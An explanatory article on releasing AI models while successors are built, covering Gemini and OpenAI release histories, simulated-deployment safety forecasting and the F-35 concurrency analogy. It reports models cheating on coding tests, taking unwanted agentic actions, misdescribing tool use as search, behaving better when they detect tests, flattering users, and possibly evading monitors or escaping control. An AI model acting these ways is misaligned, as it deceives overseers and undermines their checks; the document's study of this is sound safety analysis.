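# Deploying current AI systems while their successors are still in development

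## What it means to release one model while building the next

Parallel development means offering one AI model commercially while building a stronger successor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all work this way with their frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Customers write code and do office work with the current model while the company trains or tests its successor, often on the same chips. Weapons buyers call a similar overlap concurrency, which means producing a system before its development and testing are finished.

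Releasing one model while building a stronger one raises the question of whether a developer may deploy a system when it fully understands neither. Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, pointed out that even a model's makers find it hard to predict what abilities a very large training run will produce. The gaps in their understanding of the current model are less obvious because it has passed its tests. However, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses, regularly misses failures before deployment. Yet a developer that waited until it fully understood a model would probably release it after it had become obsolete.

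### From pretraining to retirement

A developer first pretrains a neural network on enormous amounts of text, images and other data until it has broad knowledge and skill. Further training then shapes the model's conduct: people or other AI systems demonstrate good answers or score the ones it gives, and the developer adjusts it accordingly. The starting point can also be a model already on the market. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the model card for one of Google's fast, cheap models, lists the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model's base. A successor may therefore be built from scratch or from a model customers are already using, in which case it can inherit that model's faults as well as the fixes made to it.

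The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model. When Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026, thousands of its employees were already using it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Before the public could use it, Argon had already replaced 32,000 lines of code in a video decoder and freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Developers have become more open about external releases, Ziosi and colleagues note, but far less is known about how they decide on internal use, and some researchers suspect that formal controls on it are largely absent.

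In a limited release, the developer gives selected outside organisations access. Google gave Argon first to a group of trusted cyber defenders, took part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access before release, and adjusted the model's safeguards as early testers reported back. The defenders' version lacked the guardrails on cyber work that later users would face, so Google relied on its choice of users instead of restrictions in the product. Public release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. Google planned to do this in steps too, starting with paying software developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan. Widening access in planned steps, with observation in between, is called staged release. At retirement, the developer stops offering the model.

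For any one model these stages come in order. Across a company's whole range they pile up, as they did at Google in the second half of 2026:

| Date (2026) | What the public got | What was still behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Pro in tests with partners; Gemini 4 in pretraining |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Pro, still undelivered |
| 30 September | The announcement of Gemini 4 Argon | Argon itself, in use by staff and chosen cyber defenders |
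| 10–12 November | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Gemini 4 Neon, adapted from Carbon and days from launch |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon, as Argon left the Gemini app | A cyber version of Neon, meant for trusted defenders |

The July entry, from Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026), shows three models at three different stages on a single day. The November dates come from Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Google removed Argon from the app exactly seven weeks after announcing it, and the public had it there for even less time because access came after the announcement. Models can also appear out of order. Google's chief executive had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that it was still in testing in early September,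 and Google announced Argon four weeks later.

### Why the two tracks run together

The most obvious reason to release one model while building the next is that sales of the current one help pay for frontier models, which cost billions of dollars to build. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its finances in autumn 2026 before offering shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter and had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing contracts.

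So "help to cover" is about right for 2026, though it would have overstated the case for 2025. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 against revenue of $4.6 billion, and investors made up the difference. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes these figures from the Wall Street Journal.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the cost of AI development, allows in its calculations for developers using the research computing for a model several months before its release. Part of what a customer pays for Claude in October therefore goes towards an unreleased model.

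Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, and expects to incur about half of that before December 2030. Several of the largest contracts, including those with Google and Amazon, require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A company with commitments this large loses a lot of money by holding back a finished model, even for good reasons.

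The current model and its successor also compete for chips. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and customers want more of it than the company has. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic trained models on part of one huge cluster of Amazon chips in the evening and paused during the day, when customers' use picked up. Safety tests compete for the same supply of chips.

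The share of computing that goes to serving customers varies by company. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill went to serving customers, and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, the serving share had been as high as 44%. OpenAI moved in the other direction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and serving, after research took the larger share the year before. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with few customers, spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025 and $9 million on serving users, according to figures Epoch AI took from the company's listing documents. Because the Anthropic figures combine training with internal use, outsiders can't tell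 from them how much of the 66% went to developing Claude's successors and how much to staff using existing versions of Claude.

Competition also pushes developers to keep releasing models. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash three weeks after the previous version, and Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) still described the company as trailing Anthropic and OpenAI. In early September, after Google had released four Flash models in 106 days, Meta's AI chief publicly mocked it for having fallen behind. That pressure was at least part of the reason Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks that autumn. Anthropic is under the same pressure. On thezvi's reading of its share prospectus, the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide slowdown, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses its own models to help build better ones faster. A developer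 can sincerely believe that everyone should pause and also that it would only lose customers to competitors if it paused alone.

Four models in seven weeks is less progress than it sounds. Neon is an adaptation of Carbon, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis considered its gain over Carbon small, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Capability may jump much less often than new models are released. Tests of the previous model remain a decent guide to the new one after a small change, but they may not after a large one, and version numbers don't show how large the change is.

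### Is this model safe, and what does its release do to the next one?

Arguments about early release often fail to separate whether a model is safe to release from whether releasing it makes its successor safer, and these questions can have different answers. A harmless model may still earn the billions that pay for a successor nobody knows how to control. Releasing an unsafe model could also make the next one safer, if complaints from the users it hurt led the developer to a flaw in its training methods that would have done far more damage in a stronger system.

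The hopeful view of early release is based on cases of the latter kind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, told Albergotti that Google tests heavily inside and outside the company, but that "there's nothing that can replace hundreds of millions of users testing something". OpenAI made this idea a policy, called iterative deployment, of releasing successive models early to learn from each how to make the next one safe.

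This works only if the lessons arrive in time. Google had already begun pretraining Gemini 4 when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash, so what users of 3.6 Flash discovered could not influence how that pretraining began, though it could still influence later training and safeguards. Slow harms are a harder problem. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers mostly check a model's conduct over short exchanges, while some of the worst damage, such as to users' mental health or judgment, builds up over many conversations. If that damage takes six months to show and the developer removes the model from its app after seven weeks, the developer will find out only after the removal, and the model's successors may have the same defect.

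Lessons from one model also have to carry over to the next, and there is some evidence that they can. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. During internal coding work, the monitor raised fewer alerts about Neon than it had about Carbon, the previous model. Google now also runs it on outside customers' use of Neon, so the safeguard has carried over from one model to the next and from internal to public use. Because the alert result is a comparison with Carbon, it supports the claim that Neon is better than Carbon more strongly than the claim that Neon is safe.

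Releasing a model can also help other developers, who can train their own systems on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. They pay for those outputs like any other customer, so a company may earn revenue from developers who are copying its model. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* lists the size of that revenue among the open questions about Anthropic.

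A developer can keep a model private and still use it to build the successor. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express, and a developer can use an unreleased model in the same way. Withholding a model then protects the public from that model, but the internal-public gap, the difference between a developer's best private model and its best public one, may keep widening.

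### What a developer can test and what it can take back

Deployment, in the broad sense, means putting a model to real use, whether by staff, selected partners or the public. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Before releasing Neon, for example, Google found that it took shortcuts on 2.45% of tasks in a test of cheating at coding, and that 0.09% of its actions were misaligned in a set of tests for models that act on their own. If the second rate held in ordinary use, which is far from certain, a million actions would include about 900 misaligned ones.

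Standard risk management treats evaluation as a loop in which the developer tests a model, adds safeguards and tests again. If the danger is still too high, the developer adds more safeguards, stops the deployment or recalls the model. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast, because engineers designed them for mature systems and they cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Being able to reverse a deployment matters more when the developer can't fully trust its tests.

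Reversibility is how quickly and completely a developer can undo a release. Reversing *access* means stopping people from using the model, as Google did overnight with Argon in its app. Reversing *consequences* means undoing what the model has caused, and removing Argon from a menu did not change the code it had written for the video decoder. Google seems to have considered this in a larger project, rewriting more than 800,000 lines at the core of one of its operating systems. According to Help Net Security, that work was still going through audits and review at the end of September, and code is easy to discard before it goes into production.

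The main risks of deploying a model early are these:

- undetected faults, which no test caught before people began to rely on the model
- misuse, by people who want its help to do harm
- dependence, when users build their work or their emotional lives around it
- help to rivals, who can study the model or train on its outputs
- faster racing, as each release pushes other developers to hurry theirs

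Withdrawing access deals reasonably well with the first two, at least for the future, provided the model runs on the developer's own servers. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't withdraw access. Withdrawal does little about competitors, who keep the outputs they have already collected and will not cancel a launch they have rushed. Where people have come to depend on a model, withdrawal can itself be the harm, and the faster the developer acts, the less time those people have to prepare.

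## OpenAI from GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment grew out of its gradual release of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but declined to release the full version. Over the next nine months it published GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with the smallest, and studied the effects as it went.

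### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It was still erratic, producing reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and sometimes describing fires burning under water.

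In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam and online abuse. It published a much smaller version and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (its trained parameters). It called this an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to revisit the question in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position in May and planned to release larger versions one at a time.

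| Month (2019) | Parameters of the version released | Where things stood |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI withheld the larger versions for fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners got the two largest versions; OpenAI thought many others could already build a model like the 355 million one |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
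| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI at first gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's full report on the GPT-2 release (2019), presents the gaps between versions as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models got larger. During those gaps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and watched how quickly other developers were catching up. It also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size and how much human effort that took.

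Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions. Cornell University tested how convincing people found the text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the samples. The Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but its own reached only about 95% on the largest version.

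These results were hardly reassuring, but OpenAI released the full model anyway. One reason was that the final increase in credibility looked small. According to OpenAI's November announcement, people rated the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. Other developers had also released larger models since August, so withholding this one would have offered very little protection. OpenAI said it completed the staged release to give the field a full example of one.

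Nobody could recall a version of GPT-2 once its weights were public. OpenAI could only withhold the next version, and in August it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings might lead it to do so. The largest version already existed in February, so partners could examine it months before the public got it. Developers today often lack that advantage, because they may release a model before they have finished training the next one. They then have to guess how far the lessons from the released model will apply to its successor.

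### How caution became a mistake in OpenAI's account

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its next model, GPT-3, through an API, which let outside developers use the model while it stayed on OpenAI's servers. The company could now monitor how people used the model and revoke their access. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI concluded that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have.

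In 2023 the company extended this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations. OpenAI promised to become more cautious as AGI approached, and to change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. It did not say what evidence would show that they had. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared the company to an oil firm that keeps pumping while promising to handle climate change very well later.

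By March 2025, OpenAI believed its earlier caution had been wrong. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. Developers could only practise before such a jump, so OpenAI had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. It now expected a continuous series of more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. The wording may have softened after publication, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the same passage with the word "disproportionate" in it.

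In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions and said it had become the industry standard. In *Our principles* (2026), he described the concern about GPT-2 as "a misplaced worry", though one that had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, accused the company of rewriting its history. He said the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment and that none of the caution had depended on AGI arriving suddenly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He worried that OpenAI was now setting a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

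OpenAI's 2019 statements mostly support Brundage. OpenAI justified its caution by citing the risk of spam, fake news and impersonation, and didn't mention a sudden AGI. It did say that AI researchers would eventually need rules on what to publish, and that it hoped to provide a case study, so the caution was partly practice. It is harder to judge whether the caution was excessive. Several groups could reproduce the model, so delaying it had little downside and probably didn't protect people much. But the absence of misuse by November doesn't make the worry unreasonable in February, when nobody had yet looked for any.

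### Does the argument for early release hold up?

OpenAI's argument depends on four claims:

- laboratory tests miss faults that appear in use
- capability grows in steps small enough to learn from
- society adapts better to gradual change than to sudden change
- what a developer learns from one model carries over to the next

A lot of evidence shows that tests miss faults. Before releasing GPT-3, OpenAI worried most about influence operations, meaning organised campaigns of political deception. It later stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had capped the length of GPT-3's answers to make long disinformation harder to write, but found that the cap had little effect on violations of its rules. Existing academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse OpenAI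 saw. The company spent more than six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and still said in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that what it could learn in a laboratory was limited.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case. Staff were using an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods, and it took unwanted actions of kinds that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It then trained the model further, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and restored limited access. OpenAI presented this as support for iterative deployment. The case supports trying a model in real work before trusting it, but it is weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, because OpenAI's own employees found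 these faults. When members of the public find the faults, they also suffer the consequences, which is why Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI was experimenting recklessly on people.

The claim about small steps is weaker. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes, and he doubted that OpenAI's models would differ so little from one another. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible examples of sudden jumps.

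Developers have some control over the size of the steps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in 2023 that a company could release successive checkpoints, snapshots of one model at different points in its training (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog). But small steps help only if there is enough time between them, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects progress to stay fast. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that on the current path, the next few years are likely to bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the past three years.

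Nobody has properly tested whether society adapts better to gradual releases. People and governments plausibly need time to get used to new abilities, and if companies improve their models in private for years, the eventual shock may be greater. However, releases also affect how fast AI develops. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a huge increase in spending and interest and turned OpenAI into a product company. OpenAI had listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. If a release brings the next, stronger model forward by a year, society may have less time to adapt than it would have had otherwise. Evidence is unlikely to settle this disagreement, because no one can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private.

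### What a deployed model passes on

Lessons from one model can carry over to the next, sometimes as data. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on people's conversations with it. Answers that users had flagged as wrong were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. Safeguards carry over as well. OpenAI built software to recognise text that broke its rules for GPT-3, then used it to filter the training data of later models.

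OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also describes using real conversations to test a model before release. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes identifying details and deletes the old model's last reply. The candidate model then writes a new one. Another model checks these new replies for misconduct to estimate how often the candidate will misbehave after release. Once the candidate is released, OpenAI takes the same measurement on real traffic and compares it with the estimate.

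OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the estimate might be 15 or about 7. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 behaviours whose rate changed substantially. OpenAI's usual tests, made from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. Models often detect artificial tests and may behave better as a result, but this method largely avoids that problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

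In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a baseline that assumed no change from the previous model. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average. It did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ones a developer most needs to know about. Its worst miss was on GPT-5.4 occasionally using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their biggest errors to imperfect copies of the model's tools, which better engineering might fix.

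Even a perfect copy of those tools would leave two problems. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and people may use a more capable model in ways that don't appear in older conversations. Still, the method gives developers a safety reason to have a product on the market while they build the next one. A company that released nothing until it had finished its most powerful system would have no conversations with the public to replay. It could use public collections of conversations, but when OpenAI tried one, the method's average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

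Users also shape later models, without anyone planning it, when they post the outputs they like and developers collect those posts from the web as training data. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) that GPT-3.5 was trained partly on web data that included text people had made with GPT-3. Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the text that users have already published.

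Corrêa and colleagues imitated this process with Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. They gave it 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds: rearranging stacks of blocks, planning the work of Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes into place. A program checked the answers, and the researchers trained the next generation on those that passed from every generation so far, keeping only the shortest plan for each puzzle. They repeated this until they had five new generations.

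The number of puzzles solved rose by 196% for the blocks, 401% for the rovers and 196% for Sokoban. The final model solved 154 block puzzles, up from 52, but still failed at most of them. It found longer plans, many of up to 35 steps, where the original model had mostly stopped at 20. Most of the improvement came from selecting which answers to train on. Without selection, the fifth generation solved only 79 block puzzles, although it had learned from about eleven times as many examples. The models faced the same puzzles in every round, so these gains may not extend to new ones.

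The paper also proves that this kind of selection amounts to reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose that each kept answer scores 1 and each discarded answer scores 0. Under REINFORCE, a standard method, the adjustment is

(1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) = (N₊/N) × the average of ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) over the kept answers

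Here N is the number of answers, N₊ is the number kept, and Rᵢ is the score of answer i. π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ to problem xᵢ, and ∇ marks the change to the model that would raise that probability fastest. Discarded answers score 0, so they contribute nothing. The kept answers change the model in the same direction as ordinary training on them would, so anyone who selects answers for training is in effect setting a reward.

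The experiment rewarded correct plans. When the public does the selecting, nobody specifies the reward, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that it could work against a model's safety training. Users may prefer flattery, for example, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Users may also share answers in which a model ignored one of its rules, which would teach the next model to ignore that rule more often.

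### Mistakes that a developer cannot correct

A developer can learn from its mistakes only if it survives them and keeps control of its models. Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for current models, given proper precautions. He thinks OpenAI does it mainly for commercial reasons, and that it is more or less a coincidence that safety also favors it for now. He objects to using it for stronger models, which might escape their developer's control or copy themselves elsewhere. If a company is very unsure whether such a model is safe, releasing it is a poor way to find out.

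Mowshowitz also expects safeguards to fail together. A model that can get around its safety training can probably get around the tests and monitoring too, since these take much the same skills. The first serious failure might then come without the small warnings that iterative deployment is supposed to provide. He therefore thinks the policy is good only if a developer also uses it to work out when to stop. That is difficult because each harmless release makes the previous caution look sillier, as GPT-2 shows. If capability is growing exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm will act too late.

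Mowshowitz is less convincing about 2019. He credits OpenAI with testing GPT-2 while it could still turn the model off, but OpenAI couldn't turn off any version whose weights it had published. His distinction between open and closed deployment is more useful. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can reasonably release it earlier, because it has better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI made the same point in a comment to the US government on open-weight models, noting that it had cut off groups using its models to help with cyberattacks, which it could not have done if those groups had been running the models on their own hardware.

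OpenAI concedes some of this. In its March 2025 statement, it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had made. In September 2026, Pachocki went further, reporting that reading models' written reasoning, which OpenAI relies on heavily to catch misconduct, was becoming less dependable. He believes that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Slowing down is compatible with iterative deployment and would leave more time to learn from each model, but it also amounts to admitting that learning from releases may not keep up with capability by itself.

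In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) also argues for starting early with something imperfect, but he applies the argument to safety rules instead of models. He compares AI with nuclear power and medicines, where regulators assess fairly specific dangers. The worst dangers of AI have no past accidents to study, and mature risk management could take decades. He wants companies to publish if-then commitments now and revise them as they learn. These are promises to add certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all described their first versions as preliminary. Karnofsky would judge companies more on how often they improve their commitments than on the rigour of the first draft, and in late 2024 he found few public revisions.

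The worry about irreversible mistakes applies less to Karnofsky's proposal than to OpenAI's, because a company can replace a bad rule more easily than it can recall a model that has escaped its control. The rules would still have to improve as fast as the models do, and a company can also use revisions to weaken them. Governments can't revise laws as freely, because every change reopens a political fight. Karnofsky suggests that governments require broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake in Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the companies that would write those details.

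## The F-35, built in quantity before its tests were finished

Long before AI developers, weapons buyers had to decide how much to test a product before committing to it. Under the "fly before you buy" rule, a government orders a weapon in quantity only after testing shows that the prototypes work. The opposite practice is concurrency, in which production starts while engineers are still correcting the design. The F-35, an American stealth fighter, is probably the most expensive example so far.

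### Why buyers don't wait for the tests

The United States has often used concurrency in wartime. In *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Glass (1988) cites the atomic bomb and the depth charges that the Navy developed and produced within four months in the First World War. Concurrency was rare in peacetime until the 1960s, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara began signing single fixed-price contracts for both development and production. These encouraged contractors to keep development short. The C-5 cargo plane entered production in 1968 after a shortened development. Its wings cracked in July 1969, six months after the Air Force agreed to buy a second batch, and the repairs were expensive.

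Early that same year David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, reviewed the previous decade's programmes and concluded that starting production before engineers finished development had been a repeated mistake. He made "fly before buy" official policy, but the policy lasted less than a decade. In 1977 an advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, decided that new weapons were taking too long and recommended concurrency again. The Army then bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns before the defense secretary cancelled the programme in 1985, after tests had raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness at long range. Congress later barred major programmes from going beyond "low-rate" production until they had completed their initial operational tests, which try weapons under realistic field conditions.

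There are good reasons for concurrency. A weapon that arrives late may be obsolete or miss the threat it was meant to counter. Waiting also costs money, because the factory and the design team still have to be paid. For *Design Build Concurrency* (2009), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US Navy, Birchler, Groo and Christle interviewed officials who worried that idle designers and production workers would leave and be hard to replace. An aircraft executive told them that delay can also add technical risk. If a component goes out of production during prolonged testing, engineers may have to replace it with a newer and less proven one. Glass adds some self-interested reasons, since managers like to see their weapon delivered before they move on, and contractors want the government to commit production money as soon as possible.

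Starting production before testing is finished sometimes works. The Pentagon approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the programme met its main goals without significant delays or cost increases. But if tests reveal a serious fault, the factory may have to stop while engineers redesign the weapon and modify the ones already built. The programme can then take longer than if testing had come first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, argued in *Weapon Systems* (1990) that the Pentagon could no longer afford this risk on expensive weapons. The Pentagon also had time to wait, because the Cold War was ending.

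### More than 900 aircraft before the tests ended

The Pentagon took the risk of producing the F-35 before its tests were finished. It began developing the aircraft in 2001, in three versions for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. Production started in 2006, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025).

In 2012 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start producing the F-35 so early "acquisition malpractice." Flight testing had barely begun when production started. A first prototype had flown in December 2006, so Kendall wasn't quite right if, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, he said production began years before the first test flight. He said officials had assumed their design tools, simulations and models were good enough that they wouldn't have to worry about finding problems in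 testing.

Lieutenant Colonel Jack Ramthun, a pilot and programme manager, explains in Marine Corps Gazette (2018) that the simulations missed so much because they relied on performance measurements, which engineers did not yet have for much of the F-35's new technology. In 2015, nine years into production, every 100 test flights still revealed about five new design problems. After production began, engineers found faults including cracks in the wings and fuselage, excess pressure in the fuel tanks, and trouble with the ejection seat and the pilot's helmet display. For a time they found problems faster than they could fix them, while the factory kept building aircraft with the same faults.

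Simulation was supposed to make testing less necessary, but the Pentagon needed a simulator to complete operational testing, and the simulator was years late, which delayed the tests. By May 2023, with that testing still unfinished, the programme had delivered more than 900 aircraft to the US and its allies, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023). It was buying over 125 a year, which GAO considered essentially the full rate. A law that allowed only low-rate production before the tests ended had therefore done little to limit the number of aircraft. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024, and by that May the programme had delivered over 990 aircraft, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024).

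Many of the early faults are still there. When an aircraft doesn't fully meet its contract, Lockheed asks permission to deliver it anyway. By March 2025 it had made such requests for 830 different defects or deviations, and 475 remained open, some after 15 years. Programme officials told GAO that these were largely a result of the decision to develop and produce the aircraft at the same time. The programme can close a case without repairing the whole fleet, either once it has corrected the production line and started repairing delivered aircraft, or when it accepts the fault in return for something else, such as a lower price.

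In June 2025 the programme asked for more than $283 million, partly to correct some of these defects, but it had no figure for the total cost of repairs because it kept the details in hundreds of separate documents. In the Marine Corps Gazette, Ramthun puts the cost of concurrency at more than the price of 64 F-35Bs, the Marine Corps version, but he doesn't show how he calculated this.

One fault will cost far more than $283 million. In 2008 Lockheed discovered that the aircraft's cooling system would need more air from the engine than planned. In 2013 it asked for a change to the engine, but officials decided it was too late because the programme had already finished designing and verifying the engine. The engines therefore work harder and wear out sooner, which adds an estimated $38 billion to the lifetime cost of running the fleet. Testing the engine alone would not have prevented this,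 because the engine met its original requirements, which allowed for too little cooling air.

The Pentagon's estimate for developing and buying the F-35 rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion at the end of 2023, including inflation. Concurrency can explain only part of the increase. GAO names it as a major cause, along with starting development without knowing enough about the technology. Ramthun gives equal weight to the attempt to satisfy three services with one aircraft. Its versions were supposed to have 70 to 90% in common but ended up with about 20%.

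### The same mistake with a new computer

The programme repeated the mistake with the Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) upgrade, which gives the F-35 a faster processor, more memory and better displays. The aircraft needs these for Block 4, a larger package of new weapons, sensors and other abilities. Lockheed kept building jets for TR-3 before the hardware and software were ready. In test flights, the software was unstable, the radar and cockpit displays had problems, and the system didn't start up reliably.

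In July 2023 the government stopped accepting the new jets. Losey (2026), in *Lockheed delivered record 191 F-35s as it cleared out TR-3 backlog*, reports that the halt lasted a year and that Lockheed stored dozens of new aircraft at its facilities. Lockheed kept building jets throughout. Officials thought it was too risky to leave potentially more than 100 jets parked at Lockheed's sites, so in July 2024 they began accepting them with a reduced version of the software, good enough for training but not for combat. By May 2025 they had accepted 174, withholding about $5 million in payment for each.

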